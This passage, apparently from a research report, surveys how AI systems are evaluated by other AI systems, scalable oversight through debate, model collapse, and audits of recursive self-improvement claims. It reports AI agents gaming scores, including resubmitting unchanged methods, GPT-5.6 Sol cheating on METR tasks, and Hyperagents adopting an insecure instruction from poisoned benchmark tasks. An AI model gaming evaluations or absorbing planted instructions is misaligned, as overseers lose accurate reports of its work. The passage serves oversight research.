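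Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three tests. The estimate for people is probably too high. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items, which hides any habits that some of the people shared. The reference label was also the majority view of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

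When people check a model, making different mistakes from the model matters more than agreeing with one another. In Huang and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the specialists and the first AI agent were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims, compared with about 15 expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.02, far below the 0.56 between leading models. However, most of the false claims contained planted errors, which may differ from natural ones.

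People lose this advantage if they defer to the model. Tech Times warns that a reviewer who reads a verdict and approves it is not an independent check. Reviewers can avoid this by giving their own verdicts before they see the AI's, as those specialists did, on a random sample that includes items on which the judges agree. The sample does not need to be large. In the example of two correlated judges, 100 verdicts on which the judges agreed would contain about six errors, compared with about one if the judges were independent.

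## What theory says about evaluation without outside evidence

Developers want to use as few reference labels from experts as possible and have an AI judge grade the remaining answers. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best use of its verdicts can at most halve the number of reference labels needed.

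### How many labels a judge can save

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a new model's 100,000 answers. Experts then grade a random 1,000 of them, and the judge's pass rate on those is five percentage points higher than the experts'. The developer subtracts the five points and estimates that 75% of all the answers are right. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's average bias, however large. But the correction is based on only 1,000 expert labels, and another million verdicts from the judge would not make it more precise.

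The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of the two sources, the share of the original labels that a developer still needs is

1 − r²

A correlation of 0.5 between a model's scores and the true labels reduces the number of labels needed from 1,000 to 750, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 190. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same data can reduce it further.

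They also proved that r² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model. For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives the right verdict on 900 of those 1,000 answers. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. Its value depends on what kind of mistakes they are:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | r² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
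|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reject right answers | 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 556 |
| Half of each kind | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 802 |
| All approve wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer but rejects just as many right ones. In the worst case, it approves everything and saves no labels, even though it agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that every answer is right or wrong and that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. It also assumes that the reference labels are correct and cover a random sample of answers, and that nobody has modelled which kinds of question the judge gets wrong. The judge must agree with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Comparing those two rates makes sense only if grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. Dorner and colleagues proved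 a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but it applies only to the standard correction method.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge with half as many mistakes could at best reduce 1,000 labels to 250, and one with a tenth as many could reduce them to 50. Real savings are often much smaller. When Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, their yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when the model being graded was the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

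Without any expert labels, the judge's bias remains and can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five others right, while model B gets the same 80 and ten others right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because each extra correct answer contradicts the judge's. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model gets right all the questions the judge gets right. The effect was weaker in real data. Llama-3-70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, but using its answers as the key scrambled the order of the ten best models.

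The same mathematics applies to people, so crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate save at most half the expert labels. But this limit applies to estimating a model's average score. A judge too inaccurate for that may still be good at finding individual errors for experts to check, as in the reviews of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

### When an agent accepts only proof

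Some researchers have asked whether a self-improving system could prove that each change is safe instead of relying on samples and labels. Two theorems of logic make this difficult. Both concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Even if a system could, the proof would give little assurance, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of one system in a stronger one, but then they have to ask whether the stronger system is consistent.

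Löb's theorem (1955) concerns single statements. For any statement S, a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S itself. Gödel's result follows from taking S to be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

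Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to an agent that builds its own successor. They called such agents "tiling" because each one approves another very like itself, as in a repeating pattern. The obstacle arises in four steps:

1. The agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule.
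3. It can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To approve the successor, it also has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself.

The agent would therefore have to check its successor's future actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, which it can prove are sound from its own. But that successor would need a successor with still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last.

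An agent can avoid this obstacle by accepting good evidence instead of proof. Suppose a system solves 850 of 1,000 new problems and its successor solves 900 of another 1,000. The difference of five percentage points is more than three times its standard error of about 1.5 points, which is strong evidence of improvement on problems of that kind. Neither theorem rules out collecting such evidence, and the Red Queen search relies on it.

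Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected value.

The theorems also allow for a fixed formal checker. A model that writes Lean proofs can improve indefinitely while the same kernel checks its work, and the kernel never has to prove its own consistency. The difficulty returns if the system can also replace the checker but requires a proof that the new one is sound.

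### Why copying does not improve a model

Language models do not usually wait for proofs before they act, so Löb's theorem is not what limits a model that trains on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simpler argument. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, and R those of a successor trained to predict them. The successor's average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

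H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures the unpredictability of the first model's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy of the first model. If the first model predicts heads 70% of the time for a fair coin, its successor will too.

Imperfect training changes the copy but doesn't improve it. Suppose each generation learns only from N samples of the previous one's output and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that two random outputs differ is then multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average each generation. With 100 samples, it halves in about 69 generations. Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*, and rare outputs are usually the first to disappear.

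Outside data can prevent the decline, and a small amount may be enough. Suppose each new model combines a share α of outside data with a share 1 − α of its predecessor's output. Ignoring sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the shares of outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, even though the share has fallen to 1%. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues use this model to correct the claim that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum, because the remaining error depends on the total correction over all the rounds.

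A simulation tested the larger argument. A program had to identify 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of ones and zeros. It saw eight digits of each sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and then received more digits over 14 rounds. In the closed version, the new digits came from the chosen rule. In the other two versions, they came from the true sequence. One used random positions, and the other used the positions where the predictions of the most plausible rules differed most.

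| Source of new digits | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own chosen rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, most disputed positions | 100% | 100% |

All three versions remained perfectly consistent with the digits they had accepted, so consistency did not reveal that the closed loop had stopped learning. Similarly, only human-verified prompts showed when RECURSE's judge began to get worse.

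The simulation illustrates the argument but hardly tests it. When a rule generates its own next digit, that digit can never contradict the rule, so the closed version was almost certain to fail. The other two versions had a source of digits that was never wrong and a list of candidate rules that included the true one, advantages that real evaluators seldom have. The simulation also used no language model. The paper's experiments with language models examined whether they favour patterns that short programs can generate, not whether they can improve themselves.

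Zenil and colleagues do not claim that a system needs people or human data to improve. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who wins, whatever the program predicts. They consider open-ended self-improvement harder, where the evaluator may also have to change and no fixed rule defines success.

Their argument still allows computation without new data to be useful. Processing data cannot add information about the outside world (the data-processing inequality), but it can make information already in the data usable. A model may therefore improve by checking its own arithmetic without new evidence, but such checking cannot reveal that a clinic has run out of a drug.

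### What happens when models revise their own answers

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reported the 55% fall in new information mentioned earlier. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly revised their own answers to tasks that included arithmetic, code and explanations. DeVilling measured new information by how much the text changed from one draft to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini.

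DeVilling reports that finding the right answer does not explain why the models rewrote less, because wrong answers persisted and accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. But the paper gives no accuracy figures. The instructions may have caused some of the stagnation, since they told the models to improve their answers without adding new information.

In half of the runs, the model also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a verified fact. In those runs, the amount of change was 28% higher in the fourth round than in the second. DeVilling takes this as a sign that outside evidence restarts useful reasoning, but a model that has just received a new fact will probably change its text whether or not the answer improves. The paper reports no gain in accuracy after the check.

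Research on self-correction supports the idea more firmly. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original. Unaided revision seems to work better on explicit requirements that a model can check by rereading, such as beginning every sentence with "highway".

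### Can a model prevent its own collapse?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) agree with Zenil and colleagues that errors grow exponentially when models train on earlier models' output without enough real data. But in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, they prove that a model can prevent this collapse by filtering its own output according to its confidence, with no outside validation. This result seems at first to contradict Zenil and colleagues.

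The argument by Zenil and colleagues assumes that a successor model trains on everything its predecessor produces, while in the method of Fu and colleagues it trains on only a selection. If 70% of a model's answers are right, but 90% of its most confident ones are, a successor trained only on the confident answers has more accurate training data than its predecessor typically produces. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, 70% of the selected answers would be right, and filtering would not improve the data.

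Confidence therefore has to contain real information about quality, and in a loop without outside data, that information must come from the model's earlier training. This is plausible in some areas but not in others. JEV's confidence, for example, was a useful guide on the main benchmarks but not on general prose. A filter based on confidence would also keep any error to which the model assigns high confidence. Even if the filter prevents collapse, the model may not improve.

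The 2025 paper *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* shows that training on synthetic data need not cause collapse if an external verifier, either a person or a better model, brings in outside information by selecting the data. In the paper's mathematical model, the trained system improves at first but eventually settles on the verifier's judgments, so even a good verifier can pass on its mistakes. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

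### Pushing a learned score too far

The amount of optimisation matters as well as the quality of the evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too much against a *reward model*, a model that supplies scores for training. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to represent true human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They could measure both the score being optimised and the "true" score from the large model.

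The first kept rising, while the second rose and then often fell. One method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality then followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model from its original behaviour, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly errors in the score outweigh that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for instance, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more than that raises the score but lowers the true quality. Larger reward models with more training data allowed more optimisation before quality declined.

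Later researchers tried to prevent the decline by combining several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that using the lowest score, or penalising answers on which the models' scores differed, practically eliminated overoptimisation when the system selected the best of many answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistakes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall even in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

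*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when systems rewrite themselves, the scores used to accept changes can rise while correctness on outside tests falls. If a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed.

Outside evidence can correct a self-improvement loop only if it is sound, and they also describe an experiment in which it was not. Researchers planted misleading tasks in a benchmark used by Hyperagents, a system that edits both its working agent and its own method of improvement. The tasks involved websites without a properly issued security certificate, and the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on a clean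 benchmark.

### Helping a weaker judge through debate

The main reply to all these limits is that a judge does not have to be as capable as the system it checks if someone can break the work into small enough steps. Suppose a model claims that 1,024 receipts add up to 50,000 dollars, and a second model disagrees. The judge has no time to add them all:

1. The first model states a total for each half of the receipts, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 50,000 dollars.
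2. The second model says which half has the wrong total.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half.
4. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge reads it.

If the original total is wrong, the total for at least one of the two halves must be wrong at every stage, so an honest critic who knows the correct sums can always win. The judge only has to do ten additions and check one receipt. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to argue in this way. It showed that, with two perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could settle a class of problems believed to be much larger than the class it could check from a single written argument.

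Many arguments do not divide so neatly. A dishonest model may produce a long argument whose conclusion is wrong but whose faulty step is too hard to find. The critic may know that something is wrong but be unable to show the judge where. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the problem of obfuscated arguments after encountering it in debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which an honest model can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging its parts do not change the conclusion. Nobody has established how many real arguments meet this condition.

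Experiments support debate most clearly when the debaters can see something that the judge cannot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had outside evidence as well as arguments. Some of the gain must have come from learning what the story said.

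Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate was more reliable than advice from one model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It was also more reliable than a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Those mixed results are a serious weakness for evaluating advanced models, because a judge may have all the relevant information and still not be capable enough to use it.

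A simpler approach is to have one model criticise another's work and let a person decide. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to find faults in code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers did, and evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs. DeepSeek's second judge was meant to catch such false reports.

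Oversight also becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and estimated how often the overseer would succeed at a gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale. At that gap, the stronger chess player would expect to score about ten points in 11 games. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, but only 10.0% in a game where the overseer had to find a fault deliberately hidden in code. Games may be a poor guide to real oversight, but the difference between these two results suggests that success in debate would not carry over to every kind of checking.

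Where debate or criticism does work, it can raise the limit on how many reference labels a judge can save. If it makes a judge wrong half as often as the model it grades, the maximum reduction in the number of reference labels needed rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A developer would still need reference labels to check whether the judge had become that accurate.

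## AI systems that evaluate AI research

Research is harder to score than a proof or a program because much of its value depends on the question. Lean's kernel can confirm a proof, and a test suite can pass a program, even if the result is of no use to anyone. A research reviewer can check whether the experiments ran properly and whether the data support the conclusion, but also has to decide whether the question mattered and whether the chosen measure captured it.

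Experts often disagree about research, which makes reference labels unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

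In two experiments published in the summer of 2026, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research problems. People supplied the measures of success in one experiment, but in the other the agents had to work out for themselves what would answer the question.

### Research with the measures supplied

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The human researchers, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, chose the faults. For each fault, they also picked three to five benchmarks on which the agents would try to improve the models' scores, and another to hold back. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples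 and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that it provoked the intended behaviour.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

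(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A benchmark score that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has gained half, or a 0.5 share, of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.

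The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. Humans' choice of measures contributed a lot to this result. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The human researchers also chose to reject methods that significantly reduced general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. A larger sample might have disqualified some of them.

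For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The researchers think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

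Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that agents did not need help finding a method. The comparison did not test whether they could have chosen the faults or the benchmarks, because people chose both for all the agents.

A monitor also based on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. The true number may be higher, because the monitor could miss cheating that the model does not recognise.

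### Research with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

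The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one bug in the surrounding software, and also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The personality traits seemed to be hand-picked and the results to depend on choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow and saw little that was new.

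According to the records of the two runs, the first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then stopped trying to build a detector and argued that none could exist. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. The lack of acceptances is weak evidence that the reviewing model was a good judge. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good, because both papers were poor.

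| | Ten faults | Two open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | People | People |
| Who decided what would count as evidence | People, in advance | The agents |
| Feedback during the work | A score after each training run | AI reviews of drafts |
| Final check | Held-out benchmarks and AI-run audits | The original authors |
| Result | Improvement on all ten | Two rejections |

The contrast suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at raising a given score than at deciding what would answer a question. However, the experiments also set different standards, since improving a small untrained model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. No human team attempted the two open questions in six days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers and were co-authors of the study. Some of its lead researchers are known for doubting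 that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced most of the failures.

### Telling a sound plan from a flawed one

An agent would waste less effort if it could recognise a bad plan before running the experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference. A model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The reference labels came from the conference reviewers' soundness scores, and the researchers excluded papers with middling scores or widely differing reviews.

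| Instructions to the model | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The models approved too many plans under the standard instructions and too few under the strict ones. Their ability to tell the two kinds of plan apart hardly changed, with a gap in approval rates of about 18 points under the standard instructions and 16 under the strict ones. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model under the standard instructions but rejected every plan under the strict ones.

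A filter this weak would not help an automated laboratory much. Of the 1,099 plans, 458 (42%) were flawed. At the average rates, a model with the standard instructions would approve about 927 plans, 37% of them flawed. With the strict instructions, it would approve about 323, 28% of them flawed, but it would also reject nearly two thirds of the sound plans.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have marked down some plans because of results the models could not see. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers considered flawed. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the study does not show how well people do at this task. The models tested also predate GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

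The models can recognise obvious errors. When the researchers altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Most of the models' mistakes seem to involve subtler flaws.

### Improving on a question no longer worth asking

Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints a month about its AI agent, 300 of them about flattery and 500 about deleted files. An automated researcher cuts the flattery complaints to 30. Halving those 30 would remove only 15 more complaints a month, but it would look like excellent progress on the flattery benchmark. The company could not tell from that score that it should work on deleted files instead.

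This is an example of frame lock-in, the danger that Chen, Wang and Qu describe in their survey of self-improving systems. More accurate scoring does not prevent it, because the flattery scores could all be correct. The Red Queen search replaces the test as the system improves, which keeps the scores informative but does not change the goal.

The work on the ten faults shows how lock-in could arise. Each training run took about 30 minutes, which let the agents try many methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and that others have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. An automated laboratory that favours quick feedback would keep working on the faults it can already measure. The researchers propose training a model to predict new faults from the faults of earlier models, and generating a test automatically from a few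 examples of a new fault. These tools could help identify better targets, but someone would still have to decide which ones matter most.

Regular reviews of the research question by people who gain nothing from a higher score could catch lock-in, but could also end good projects too soon. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small, weak tests, so a rule to change direction more readily might have made their work worse.

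### How scoring choices shape reports of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a set of programming tasks to measure a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long a model can run without stopping.

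When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the cheating attempts removed data on some of the most informative tasks. R&D World reports that the resulting estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures robust.

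The 24-fold range arises because a cheating attempt gives little evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underrate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overrate it. The lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful for estimating how often the model will do the work as asked. Even that figure may be too high, because METR counted any cheating it missed as success.

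In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This measure of Anthropic's progress depends on what counts as leading and how the company divides up the work. If Claude led 26 one-day projects and people led 74 ten-day projects, Claude would lead 26% of the projects but only about 3% of the working days.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The ratings could be too generous to Claude, but they might also be too harsh, since Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Without independent ratings of the same work, outsiders cannot estimate the error in either direction.

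The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). But Claude's share takes time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

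OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

### How often papers test the recursion itself

A system can improve without getting better at improving itself, so a claim of recursive self-improvement needs evidence about the process as well as the result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant, 90 of which apply the label to their own systems. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked each outcome independently.

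Repeated runs and unused test tasks matter because random variation in scores can look like progress. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that it will accept about four of them on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 times their standard deviation. The best of 150 methods in the experiment on the ten faults benefited from the same kind of luck, so that experiment's held-out benchmarks are important.

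Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that the system had become better at making improvements. The direct test is to give an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure identical copies of a system and equal resources, then compare the results. Only four of the 26 did this. One, on a system called MetaRSI, found that the later procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

A single run is not enough to tell whether a procedure has improved, because the system it works on changes too. For example, an early version of the procedure might be used on system A and a later version on system B. If both versions would add 10 points to A and 80 to B, the later one will look much better even though they are equally good.

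The Red Queen search and RECURSE are both among the 26. Their experiments compared a changing evaluator with a frozen one. This tests whether letting the evaluator change is useful, but not whether a later procedure is better than an earlier one when both start from the same point. The audit also weakens the Red Queen result on Olympiad proofs. Without Red Queen's own grader on the marking panel, its proof writer averaged 4.03 marks, compared with 4.08 for the hand-designed system.

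The audit provides a small test of AI as a judge of research. An AI assistant first classified the studies, and a person independently classified a random sample. They disagreed in 177 cases, and a third reader, who did not know which answer came from the AI, agreed with the person in 174 of them. The assistant had classified 66% of the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the audit as testing on unused tasks, but the final figure was 41%. The models on SoundnessBench also judged research too favorably.

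The 60% figure for all 90 studies is therefore probably too high, because it rests mostly on the assistant's work. Among the sampled studies that used the label for their own systems, the share was 45%, and 14% had checked repeated runs. The finding of four in 26 is more reliable because a person classified those comparisons separately. The audit covers only papers that use the phrase, and a paper may omit experiments that its researchers ran.

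### Outside evaluators and audits

Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose that papers report the evidence that matches each claim. A paper that claims only a better system would need a test on unused tasks, while one that claims a better improvement procedure would need the comparison from identical starting points. Readers could then see at once what a study had left untested. The main objection is that repeating a process that trains models or runs many agents is expensive. The standard also wouldn't cover work that companies never publish.

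That unpublished work may be the most important. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In that case, outsiders can check the claims only if the companies give them access. OpenAI, for example, gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version of the model, and METR then published an unfavorable finding about the model.

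OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post because it drew on sensitive information. The published result was unflattering, which suggests that they did not suppress bad news in this case. Readers still cannot tell what they removed, and an evaluator that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. Companies do have legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses that publication could expose.

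Independent evaluators still have to make judgment calls. METR had to decide how to treat cheating, and Kirgis and colleagues had to decide which questions were open enough to be a fair test. They recommend that teams with different expectations run such evaluations, disclose their views and publish their disagreements. Evaluators can also publish the result under each reasonable scoring rule, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

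Anthropic's index would be a good place to try an outside audit. Independent researchers could draw a random sample of the work behind it and rate each piece without seeing Claude's rating. With 400 pieces, they could estimate a share of about 26% to within roughly four percentage points, and the disagreements would show whether Claude's ratings were too generous. They would need access to confidential projects, so Anthropic would probably want to approve what they published. An advance agreement could let it remove technical details but not change or withhold the figures.
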